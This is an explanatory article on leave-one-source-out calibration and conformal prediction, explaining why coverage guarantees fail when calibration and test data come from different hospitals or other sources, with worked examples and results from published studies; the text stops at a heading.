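# Leave-one-source-out calibration and the validity of predictive uncertainty when data sources differ

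## What is leave-one-source-out calibration, and what is it meant to guarantee?

Leave-one-source-out calibration is a method for putting error margins around the predictions of a statistical or machine-learning model. It is used when a model trained on data from several sources, such as hospitals or laboratories, will be applied to a source that was not in the training data. An analyst leaves out each source in turn, trains the model on the rest, and records its errors on the source left out, then uses those errors to set the width of the margins. The method combines grouped cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy, with conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use past errors to set margins with a stated probability of containing the true value.

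In a typical example from intensive care, *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 patient records from 82 hospitals to train and test models that predict, from the first day's data, whether a patient will die in hospital. The data were split by hospital rather than by patient, with about 60% of the hospitals used for training, 10% for defining patient groups, 10% for setting the error margins and 20% for testing. Testing therefore resembles using the model in a hospital that has just bought it, because no data from the test hospitals, which may differ in their patients and in how they take measurements, were used to build it.

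Suppose the model gives such a patient a 7% probability of dying. A doctor who wants to know how far to trust this prediction can ask for a prediction set, a set of possible answers that here can contain "survives", "dies", both or neither. Each answer gets a score that measures how badly it fits the model's prediction, and the set contains every answer whose score is at most some threshold. You et al. use one minus the probability that the model assigns to the answer, so "survives" scores 0.07 and "dies" scores 0.93. A threshold of 0.6 would include only "survives", and a threshold of 0.95 would include both. When the answer is a number, such as days in hospital, the usual score is the absolute error, and the set is an interval centred on the prediction.

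Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The user chooses a target coverage of 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%. The next step is to find a threshold that achieves this target.

### Split conformal prediction

The standard way to find the threshold is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present it as a short algorithm:

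1. Divide the data into a training part and a calibration part with n observations.
2. Train the model on the training part alone, and fix the score.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration observation, and sort the n scores.
4. Take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, return every answer that scores no higher.

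The two parts must be separate because models overfit. Errors on the training data tend to be smaller than errors on new data, so a threshold taken from the training errors would be too low.

Suppose a model predicts length of stay, with 19 calibration patients and a 90% level. The rank is ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the second-largest of the 19 errors. If the three largest errors are 4.1, 5.2 and 9.4 days, the threshold is 5.2 days, and a patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets an interval from 0.8 to 11.2 days. Nine calibration patients would be just enough for this level, and the threshold would be the largest error. With eight, the rank would still be nine but there would be only eight errors, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the interval includes every possible answer.

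To prove this, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new patient's true answer, which nobody knows yet. Let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, and suppose that k is at most n and no two scores are equal.

- The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of S₁, …, Sₙ.
- This happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ has rank k or lower among all n + 1 scores.
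- **If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable**, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.
- The probability of coverage is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

For the 19 patients, this gives 18/20, exactly 90%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives the same exact formula for any n. Rounding up can raise coverage above the chosen level by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise coverage further.

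Exchangeability means that reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed list. The proof uses exchangeability only in its third line, and it doesn't assume that the model is good. A poor model makes large errors, which raise the threshold and widen the intervals, but its coverage is still right.

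Data from several sources are usually not exchangeable. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives the example of pupils sampled by classroom. Pupils who share a classroom may be more alike, so shuffling pupils between classrooms changes the joint distribution. In the hospital case, if the model errs more at the new hospital than at the old ones, the new patient's score is more likely to rank near the top than near the bottom, and the third line of the proof is false. The paper uses a weaker condition, hierarchical exchangeability, under which swapping whole sources, or observations within a source, leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

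### What the guarantee leaves out

Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average, and it averages over more than users tend to assume.

The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) reports a milder real case, in which a conformal method produced intervals for hospital length of stay with a 95% target. The intervals covered between 96.2% and 99.7% of patients in four of five groups, but only 81.7% in the group with the hardest cases. No method can fix this completely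 without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that, for continuously distributed inputs and numerical answers, a method that guaranteed coverage at every input could not keep its intervals finite.

The 90% is also an average over draws of the calibration data. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that clinic staff calibrate a model once and then use it on patient after patient, whereas the theorem describes what happens on average if they collect fresh calibration data each time. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, for independent draws with continuous scores, the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is α(n + 1) rounded down. With the 19 patients above, this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage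 points. About 42% of calibration sets would give less than 90% coverage, and about 8% would give less than 80%. With 1,000 calibration patients, the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

When data come from several hospitals, You et al. treat coverage over all patients, within a patient group and within a hospital as separate targets, because too much coverage at one hospital can offset too little at another in the overall figure.

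The word "calibration" can also mislead because it often describes stated probabilities. A model is calibrated in that sense if, among the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk of death, 20% die. Split conformal prediction doesn't require or produce this kind of calibration. For example, *JUCAL* (2026) introduces a method for correcting classifiers' probabilities, but in its experiments the corrected model and its competitors all reached about the same coverage after the same conformal step on fresh calibration data. At that stage, better probabilities can make the prediction sets smaller.

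### Sources, and the ways in which they differ

A source is one origin of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, an electrode, a camera or a benchmark dataset. Other terms for it are environment, domain, site and group. How data are divided into sources is partly the analyst's choice. In a second experiment, You and colleagues used six care units within a single hospital as the sources, instead of separate hospitals.

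Sources can differ in the joint distribution of the input X and the answer Y. This distribution factors as P(X) times P(Y given X) or as P(Y) times P(X given Y), and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of each kind of shift in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
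|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the inputs | P(Y given X) | A model trained on younger patients meets an older population |
| Label shift | P(Y), the frequency of the answers | P(X given Y) | A disease is more common at one hospital but produces the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X), the relation of answer to input | Often nothing; in the pure case, P(X) | A revised treatment protocol changes the outcomes of patients with the same features |

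Concept shift can also come from different standards of care between centres, or from unrecorded patient characteristics that affect the outcome, such as genomic alterations (*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, 2026).

Differences in the inputs are easy to find. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared one Swiss and two American collections of intensive-care data, totalling 216,536 stays. For each pair of collections, they tested 48 measurements, such as blood pressure, and between 18 and 29 of them differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. In samples this large, however, statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a difference. The two American collections had the largest number of significant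 differences, 29, but only seven measurements in that pair showed a medium or large difference, compared with 16 and 18 in the Swiss–American pairs.

It is much harder to tell from the inputs which shift has occurred. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that does well at the hospital where it was developed and badly at another. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently at the two hospitals and apply the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to patients from the first hospital who resemble those at the second. The correction barely helps because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment. The same patient produces different readings at each, which changes both the distribution of readings and their relation to sepsis. Butler and colleagues hold that such mixtures are more common in healthcare than any pure type of shift.

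### The usual recipe

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, write m for the number of sources and nᵢ for the number of observations in source i. Let (Xᵢⱼ, Yᵢⱼ) be the j-th observation in source i, let N = n₁ + … + nₘ be the total, and give the new source the number m + 1. The usual form of leave-one-source-out calibration for numerical answers is then as follows:

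1. For each source i, train a model f₋ᵢ on all the other sources.
2. Score every observation in source i with that model: Rᵢⱼ = |Yᵢⱼ − f₋ᵢ(Xᵢⱼ)|.
3. Put all N scores into one list, and let q be the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest.
4. Train a final model f on all m sources. For an input x from the new source, return the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With five hospitals of 200 patients each, the recipe would require six rounds of training and yield 1,000 scores, and q at the 90% level would be the 901st smallest score. The first two steps are ordinary leave-one-group-out cross-validation. They are used because predicting a group from a model fitted to all the others emulates prediction for a new group, as *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) explains. Cross-validation would then average the results into one figure for accuracy, but the recipe takes a high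 quantile of them because a margin has to hold for most patients, not just the average one.

The rotation also saves data. You et al. had 82 hospitals, enough to set some aside for calibration alone. An analyst with five hospitals who set one aside would learn how the model errs at only one unfamiliar hospital, and would lose a fifth of the training hospitals.

Pooled calibration is the common alternative. The analyst combines the patients from all hospitals and holds out a random share for calibration. Other patients from the same hospitals are used to train the model, so the scores measure its errors on new patients from hospitals already in the training data. Leave-one-source-out scores instead measure errors on patients from hospitals excluded from training.

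In the length-of-stay data from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data*, the total variance was 50.6 days squared, of which 46.7% lay between patients, 12.5% between hospitals and 40.8% between regions. A very crude model that learned only the average stay of each hospital and region it had seen would make errors with a standard deviation of about 4.9 days at a familiar hospital, about 5.5 days at a new hospital in a familiar region, and about 7.1 days in a new region. Pooled calibration would always set the margin for a familiar hospital, even when the model was used elsewhere. Leaving out one hospital at a time would give a suitable margin for a new hospital in a familiar region, but one too narrow for a new region, for which the analyst would have to leave out whole regions. The source to leave out is therefore the kind of unit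 that will be new when the model is put into use.

Users want a guarantee of coverage on a new source. The basic version requires that one observation from source m + 1 fall inside its interval with probability at least 1 − α, where the probability is also averaged over which source is drawn. Duchi and colleagues define a stricter version, (α, δ)-coverage, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals cover at least a fraction 1 − α of the observations in the new source. The stricter version is closer to what a single hospital needs, since good coverage at other hospitals doesn't help it.

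The rank argument does not establish either form of the guarantee for the usual recipe. It requires one score function, fixed before calibration, and n + 1 exchangeable scores. The recipe takes its scores from m different models, then centres the interval on the final model f, whose errors at an unfamiliar source nobody has measured. No theorem guarantees that the learning algorithm will make f more accurate than each f₋ᵢ, though one may hope so because f is trained on one more source. The N scores are also not exchangeable with the new one, because patients at the same hospital share its peculiarities.

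*Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* (2026) sets the interval width from errors on a validation set separated by groups, uses the same set to select the model, and then refits the selected model on the full training data. The paper states that its intervals therefore have no distribution-free coverage guarantee, and it checks them on alloy compositions held out for testing.

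Duchi and colleagues keep the leave-one-out models but use a wider interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest of the m predictions f₋ᵢ(x), with a margin added at both ends. To set the margin, they take a high quantile of the errors within each source, then a high quantile of those m quantiles. They prove that this interval has (α, δ)-coverage, assuming that the sources, including the new one, are exchangeable.

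## Why does coverage fail when calibration data and test data come from different sources?

An example with hospital stays shows how far coverage can fall when prediction errors tend to be larger at a new source than in the data used to set the threshold.

Suppose a model predicts how many days each patient will stay in hospital. Patients at some hospitals stay longer than their condition would suggest, and patients at others go home sooner. This difference is the hospital's offset, and the offsets follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each patient's stay also varies by random noise, which follows the same distribution. The training data cover many hospitals, and the inputs identify each patient's hospital, so the model has learned the offset of every hospital in the training data. For any other hospital, it predicts the average offset, which is zero.

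In pooled calibration, the model already includes the offsets of the calibration patients' hospitals, so its errors are only the N(0, 1) noise. Since 90% of draws from N(0, 1) lie within 1.645 of zero, the interval is the prediction ±1.645 days, which covers 90% of new patients from the same hospitals.

At a new hospital, the error is the offset plus the noise. Its variance is 2 and its standard deviation about 1.41 days, so the same interval covers only 75.5% of patients on average. The new score falls in the top tenth of the calibration scores 24.5% of the time instead of 10%. Coverage cannot exceed 90% at any new hospital, because any offset moves the errors away from zero. If the offset is 2 days, coverage is about 36%.

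Leave-one-source-out scores come from models trained without data from the hospital in question, so they include its offset. The signed scores follow N(0, 2), and 90% of their absolute values are below 2.326. The wider interval restores 90% coverage on average over new hospitals, but not at each one.

| Offset of the new hospital, in days | Coverage with pooled calibration (±1.645) | Coverage with leave-one-source-out calibration (±2.326) |
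|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% |
| Average over new hospitals | 75.5% | 90% |

### Why many patients cannot replace many sources

Each leave-one-source-out score in the example has the same distribution as the new patient's score, but the scores are not exchangeable. Patients at one hospital share an offset, so their scores tend to be large together or small together, and the new patient comes from none of these hospitals.

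The effect is clearest when the analyst leaves out just one hospital, with thousands of patients. Its scores give an interval of ±1.645 days if its offset is 0, and ±3.28 days if its offset is 2. Averaged over the possible offsets of both the hospital left out and the new one, coverage is about 85%. More patients from the same hospital would not raise this figure, because they all share one offset. The example reaches 90% only because it has many hospitals, whose offsets balance out.

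Lee and colleagues point out that when every source contributes exactly one observation, hierarchical exchangeability is the same as ordinary exchangeability, so the rank argument holds again.

### Good average coverage can hide badly served sources

With leave-one-source-out calibration, about 30% of new hospitals in the example get less than 90% coverage. About one hospital in 22 has an offset of at least 2 days either way, and coverage there is 63% or lower. Average coverage is still 90% because most hospitals get more than that. An interval of ±3.28 days would give at least 90% coverage at about 95% of hospitals, which is (α, δ)-coverage with δ near 0.05, but it is 41% wider than the leave-one-source-out interval.

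Coverage can also fail for known sources. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) explains that pooled calibration is valid only for the mixture of sources in the sample. Suppose there are two known hospitals with equal numbers of patients, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 day at the first and 2 days at the second. Pooled calibration for 90% coverage sets an interval of about ±2.6 days, which covers 99% of patients at the first hospital and 81% at the second. If the model were then used mostly at the second hospital, coverage would fall well short of 90%.

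Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, found that coverage varied by region when they sorted satellite images from five parts of the world into 62 types of land use. Their method calibrates each prediction on the region whose images most resemble the new image. With a 90% target, overall coverage was 88.6%. It was near or above 90% in Africa, the Americas and Oceania but lower in Asia and Europe, even though all five regions had supplied calibration data.

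Averages can also mislead an analyst choosing between calibration methods. You and colleagues compared a single threshold for all intensive-care patients with separate thresholds for patients with and without a certain measurement on record. They judged each method by how far coverage strayed from 90% in the worse of the two groups. When they averaged each group's errors over hospitals before picking the worse group, using two thresholds reduced this deviation by 1.8 percentage points for a logistic regression model and 0.8 points for a neural network. When they computed the deviation inside each hospital first, the reductions were 0.7 and 0.1 points. Nearly all of the difference arose because averaging let hospitals with too much coverage cancel out hospitals with too little.

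Coverage can be just as uneven between outcomes. With a tree-based model and separate thresholds for the two measurement groups, overall coverage in the same data was 89.5%, but the prediction sets included "dies" for only 16.1% of the patients who died. These errors had little effect on overall coverage because under 11% of patients died. If the death rate was 10%, coverage among survivors was about 98%. At a hospital that differed only in having a 20% death rate, a pure label shift, overall coverage would be about 81%, even though coverage within each outcome would be unchanged.

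### How far coverage can fall

A general upper bound on the loss of coverage uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Coverage is the probability that the score is at most the threshold. Let d be the total variation distance between the score distributions at the old sources and the new one. For any given threshold, this probability differs between the two distributions by at most d. So if the calibration procedure has coverage of at least 1 − α on the old sources, and the new observation is independent of the calibration data, coverage on the new source is at least 1 − α − d.

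For pooled calibration in the hospital example, d averages 0.166 over new hospitals. The bound guarantees coverage of at least 73.4%, close to the actual 75.5%. For a hospital with an offset of 2 days, d is 0.566, the bound guarantees at least 33.4%, and actual coverage is 36%.

This bound depends only on the distribution of the scores. A new hospital may have different patients, equipment and record-keeping, but if the scores have the same distribution, coverage is unchanged. This is true of the new hospital with an offset of 0, where pooled calibration achieves the full 90% coverage. Covariate shift can therefore be harmless, but it can also change coverage. Suppose an interval covers 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. It covers 90% overall where a third of patients are older, but only 85% where two thirds are.

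### The weighted bound

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the data. It also lets the analyst give more weight to observations that are likely to resemble the new one. For split conformal prediction, the method has three steps:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of the n calibration observations.
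2. Divide each weight by w₁ + … + wₙ + 1 to get a normalised weight w̃ᵢ. The normalised weights add up to slightly less than 1, and the remainder goes to an imaginary score of infinity.
3. Take as the threshold the smallest value at which the scores up to and including it carry a total weight of at least 1 − α.

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction, so the bound covers the ordinary method as well:

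**coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ))**

The terms have the following meanings:

- Z is the list of all n calibration observations followed by the new one, each with its input and true answer.
- Zⁱ is the same list after calibration observation i and the new observation have swapped places.
- R(Z) and R(Zⁱ) are the lists of scores that the model gives to the observations in Z and Zⁱ.
- d_TV is the total variation distance, here between the joint distributions of these two lists of scores.
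- The sum runs over the n calibration observations.

An observation adds nothing to the sum if swapping it with the new one leaves the joint distribution unchanged. When the data are exchangeable, this is true of every observation, so the method keeps its full coverage whatever weights the analyst chose. An observation from a very different source adds a large distance, but a low weight reduces its effect.

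When the observations are independent, each distance in the sum is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the score of observation i and the new score. Suppose there are 500 calibration patients from hospitals much like the new one, with dᵢ = 0.05, and 500 from quite different hospitals, with dᵢ = 0.4. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 37 percentage points under the bound. Lowering the second group's weights to 0.1 reduces this maximum loss to 15 points, but fewer patients then effectively determine the threshold, which makes it less stable. If all the weights are zero, the bound rules out any loss, but every interval is infinitely wide.

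These weights reflect a judgement made in advance, for example that hospitals in the same region resemble each other. They differ from likelihood-ratio weights, which depend on each patient's inputs and correct for a known covariate shift.

### When the bound is loose

The bound can exceed the actual loss even in simple cases. For pooled calibration in the hospital example, it allows a loss of about 21.6 points, about 1.5 times the actual 14.5. The simpler argument gave a lower figure, 16.6 points, because it uses a direct comparison of the new score with the old ones, whereas a swap changes two places in the list.

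For leave-one-source-out scores, clustering by source causes the mismatch. With many hospitals, actual coverage in the example is 90%, so no coverage is lost. But swapping the new patient with a patient from an old hospital puts the new patient in a group whose shared offset they lack. This changes the joint distribution of the scores, so the sum in the bound stays above zero no matter how many hospitals there are. The bound therefore cannot explain why the procedure works when sources are exchangeable, which requires an argument that treats whole sources as the units.

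Some versions of the bound use the distance between the raw observations, which is easier to interpret but can be much larger than the distance between their scores. For example, if one of the inputs is the hospital's name, data from a new hospital never overlap with the old data, so the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Barber and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which the answer always depends on the inputs in the same linear way but the inputs are correlated over time. Under mild conditions on the inputs, the distance between the score lists shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, while the distance between the raw data does not.

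The loss also adds to α, which matters when the target is strict. If α is 0.01 and the sum is 0.05, the miss rate can be as high as 6%, six times the intended rate. The bound also does not give the direction of the error. Coverage will tend to be too low if answers vary more at the new source, and too high if they vary less.

The main practical difficulty is that the distances are unknown. To estimate them, an analyst needs labeled observations from the new source, which could instead be used to measure coverage directly. The bound is more useful for explaining why small differences between sources cause small losses of coverage, and for choosing weights, than for certifying an interval at a particular hospital.

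### Losses measured between real sources

One of the largest measured losses of coverage comes from sepsis data. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, combined four studies with 936 patients, of whom 248 died. They left out each study in turn and pooled the other three. They used a random 70% of the pooled patients to train a model that predicts death from gene activity in the blood, calibrated it on the remaining 30%, and tested it on the study left out. With a 90% target, mean coverage was 56.4% when the model used 7,660 individual genes and 91.0% when it used 50 summary scores for groups of related genes.

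The two models were about equally poor at predicting who would die, only slightly better than chance, but they differed in confidence. The gene model's probabilities were badly wrong at new hospitals, so its scores shifted much more than the summary model's. Averaging over many genes may remove some of the differences between laboratories. The evidence is limited because there were only four studies, and the smallest had 35 patients. The summary model's coverage also varied between studies. Its mean was one point above the 90% target, but coverage missed the target by 2.6 points on average, so at least one study must have had less than 90%.

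Low coverage can have causes other than differences between sources, so a useful control is to calibrate on data from the same source as the test data. When Shukla and colleagues calibrated on labelled patients from the held-out study, coverage came close to 90% for every type of input. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports the same pattern for CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Coverage met its target on familiar data, fell short on data from a new domain, and recovered after recalibration on 1,000 images from that domain. In both cases, the conformal method worked once the calibration data matched the test data.

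Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, using earlier data for each prediction, and got 85.2% coverage with a 90% target. As a control, they shuffled the same data into random order, which makes them exchangeable, and coverage was 89.9%. They also used 1,119 American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in the other 1,957, and got 74.3% coverage.

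Calibrating on a single source can also reduce coverage. Yang and Jin predicted a wealth index for urban and rural places, with a 90% target and 100 random splits of the data. When they calibrated on one type of place and tested on the other, coverage was as low as about 60%. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, the sources are two collections of retinal photographs. For one neural network, coverage was 90.5% on the collection used for calibration and 65.7% on the other. Three alternative scores for building the prediction sets gave between 67% and 77% coverage on the second collection, so even the best recovered less than half of the loss.

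Prediction sets often grow on unfamiliar data because the model is less confident, but they may not grow enough to maintain coverage. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, the average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses when the images came from another type of device, but coverage still fell from 90.4% to 84.2%.

Some coverage losses are much smaller. In *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction*, coverage was 89.9% with random splits and 85.1% with splits that tested on new chemical scaffolds. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), coverage changed by less than one point when a model of product ratings was tested on new users and a model of toxic comments on comments about different demographic groups. It fell by 8 points when a model of forest types was tested on new wilderness areas.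 The loss depends on how the scores change, so the label "distribution shift" on a dataset is a poor guide to its size.

Setting thresholds on sources held out from training does not always help. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) compares thresholds set on the training sources with thresholds set on held-out sources. A new source passed if the prediction sets contained the right answer for at least 90% of the cases in every class. For satellite images, 7% of new sources passed with thresholds from the training sources and 23% with thresholds from held-out ones. For photographs of wild animals, the share rose from 53% to 73%. For tissue images, where each patient was a source, it fell from 45% to 33%, though results varied widely between runs. There were only 43 patients, and holding some out for calibration left fewer for training, which may have made the model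 worse.

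## Does leaving a source out correctly predict how a model will do on a new source?

Leaving a source out gives a nearly correct, slightly pessimistic prediction on average, but an estimate from a handful of sources can be far too high or too low. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy, because researchers mainly use leave-source-out cross-validation to estimate it. The evidence also matters for prediction intervals, since a margin based on errors at left-out sources will suit a new source only if the errors there are of similar size.

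### What the estimate measures

Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, assume that each source has its own parameters, drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and that the new source comes from the same distribution. Leaving out each of the K sources in turn gives K average errors. Because the sources are exchangeable, these errors all have the same expected value. Each left-out source is not used in training and comes from the same distribution as the new source, so the average of the K errors is an unbiased estimate of the expected error on a new source for a model trained on K − 1 sources.

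Leaving a source out gives a pessimistic estimate because it tests models trained on K − 1 sources, while users get a model trained on all K, which will usually do a little better. Random splits and pooled calibration have a more serious problem, which is that they estimate the error on familiar sources no matter how much data is collected. Geras and Sutton trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, treating ten product categories as sources. As they added categories or reviews, the leave-source-out estimate approached the true error on a new category, while the random-split estimate settled at a lower value.

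We can calculate the size of the pessimism in a simple version of the hospital example. Suppose the model predicts the average stay at its K training hospitals, hospital offsets and patient noise both have variance 1, and each hospital has so many patients that its average is known exactly. The expected squared error at a new hospital is 2 + 1/K, while the leave-one-hospital-out estimate averages 2 + 1/(K − 1).

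| Number of hospitals | Expected squared error at a new hospital | Average estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 2.25 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0.34 |

With five hospitals, the bias is 0.05 and the standard deviation is nearly 18 times that. Which five hospitals the analyst has therefore matters far more than training on only four of them.

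This variability comes from having so few sources. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) makes the same point about radio recordings cut into segments, where both the bias and the variance depend on the number of independent recordings, not the number of segments. Some people instead blame leaving out one unit at a time, but *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) gives reason to doubt that. For ordinary data, under conventional learning conditions, leaving out one observation at a time generally gives the lowest variance of any K-fold design.

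Putting an error bar on the estimate is also hard. Geras and Sutton proved that its variance has no unbiased estimator. Any such estimator would have to combine products of pairs of observed errors, whose expected values depend on the average errors and on how the errors vary together. The weights that give the right variance do not make the averages cancel. The variance they studied also leaves out the largest part of the uncertainty in the table, because it treats the K sources as fixed and includes only the variation from drawing fresh data from each. It shrinks to zero as the data grow, whereas the standard deviations in the table already assume unlimited patients.

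Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, object to assuming that all sources are the same size and to training on the remaining sources combined. In their example, three sources have means −μ, 0 and μ, each source has ten observations with variance 1, and the model predicts the average of its training data. Leaving out the middle source gives an expected squared error of 1.05 for any μ, because the means of the outer sources cancel out. Leaving out either outer source gives 10.05 when μ = 2.

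Their alternative trains on one source at a time. This answers a different question, since few people with three sources would train on only one. But the example shows that the error at a left-out source depends on where it lies among the others. A model can do much worse than the average estimate on a new source near the edge of the range.

### A test on five collections of electrocardiograms

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested the method most directly in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*. They combined 103,438 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from five sources: three in China, one in the United States, and one mostly in Germany. They tested four models on detecting 16 diagnoses and normal sinus rhythm: two neural networks (a residual network and a transformer), logistic regression, and XGBoost,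 a method based on decision trees.

The researchers treated each of the five sources in turn as the new source. They used the other four to train a final model and to predict its performance, once by random 4-fold cross-validation and once by leaving out each of the four sources in turn. They then compared both predictions with the model's actual performance on the new source.

Performance here means macro-AUC, the average AUC over diagnoses. The AUC for one diagnosis is the probability that the model ranks a random recording with that diagnosis above a random recording without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, a positive mean error means that cross-validation was too optimistic. Total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the mean error and the standard deviation (SD).

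| Model | Random splits: mean error (SD) | Leave-source-out: mean error (SD) | Total error, random splits | Total error, leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.001 (0.045) | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) | 0.076 | 0.026 |

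Random splits were too optimistic for all four models. Leaving sources out removed nearly all of this bias for three of them. Total error in the estimates fell by about two thirds for XGBoost, but by only 14% for the residual network, because its estimates varied so much between test sources. It fell least for the transformer, by about 6%, because leaving sources out replaced optimism with almost as much pessimism. Results were similar for micro-AUC, which pools all diagnoses before computing the AUC, with random splits too optimistic by 0.06 to 0.18.

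Five test sources are too few to confirm that the bias is close to zero. The residual network's mean error is −0.006, with a standard error of about 0.06 even if the five tests are treated as independent. They are not independent, because they share training data. The results are compatible with the small pessimism the theory predicts, but also with a moderate bias in either direction.

Leinonen and colleagues also tested the case where researchers have only one source and so cannot leave one out. They trained on one source, ran 5-fold cross-validation within it, and tested on each of the other four. When they averaged the errors for each combination of training source, model and type of AUC, cross-validation was too optimistic in 39 of 40 cases. It overstated macro-AUC by as much as 0.134.

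### Can a classifier tell the sources apart?

Leaving out whole sources makes a difference only if the sources differ. To check whether they do, Leinonen and colleagues trained a residual network on 70% of the data to identify which source a recording came from, and tested it on the other 30%. Always guessing the largest source would be right 42.4% of the time. The network was right 62.5% of the time using the diagnoses alone, 96.9% using the recording with the patient's age and sex, and 97.3% using all of these together.

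When a model can recognise the source, it can use this to score higher on random splits. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) describes two such shortcuts. A model can memorise quirks of each group of patients, and it can rank patients partly by whether they come from a group where the outcome is common. *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets* (2026), on recognising tree species from laser scans, gives an extreme case. Of the 33 species, 18 occur in only one dataset, so recognising the dataset is often nearly enough to identify the species.

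High accuracy in this check does not prove that a diagnostic model will fail elsewhere. The collections had recordings of different lengths, and the researchers padded short ones with zeros, so the network may have learned to recognise the padding. Low accuracy would not rule out failure either, because a classifier that sees only the inputs cannot detect concept shift, such as a difference in diagnostic habits. For coverage, it would be more relevant to check whether the scores differ between sources.

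The gap between random and source-based validation varies widely in recent work. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, a model of respiratory infections had a macro-AUC of 0.770 in internal validation and 0.684 when researchers left out each of seven hospitals in turn. In *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives*, a model that identified attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans had an accuracy of 74.8% with random splits and an average of 74.9% over seven left-out sites.

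### Good ranking does not ensure good coverage

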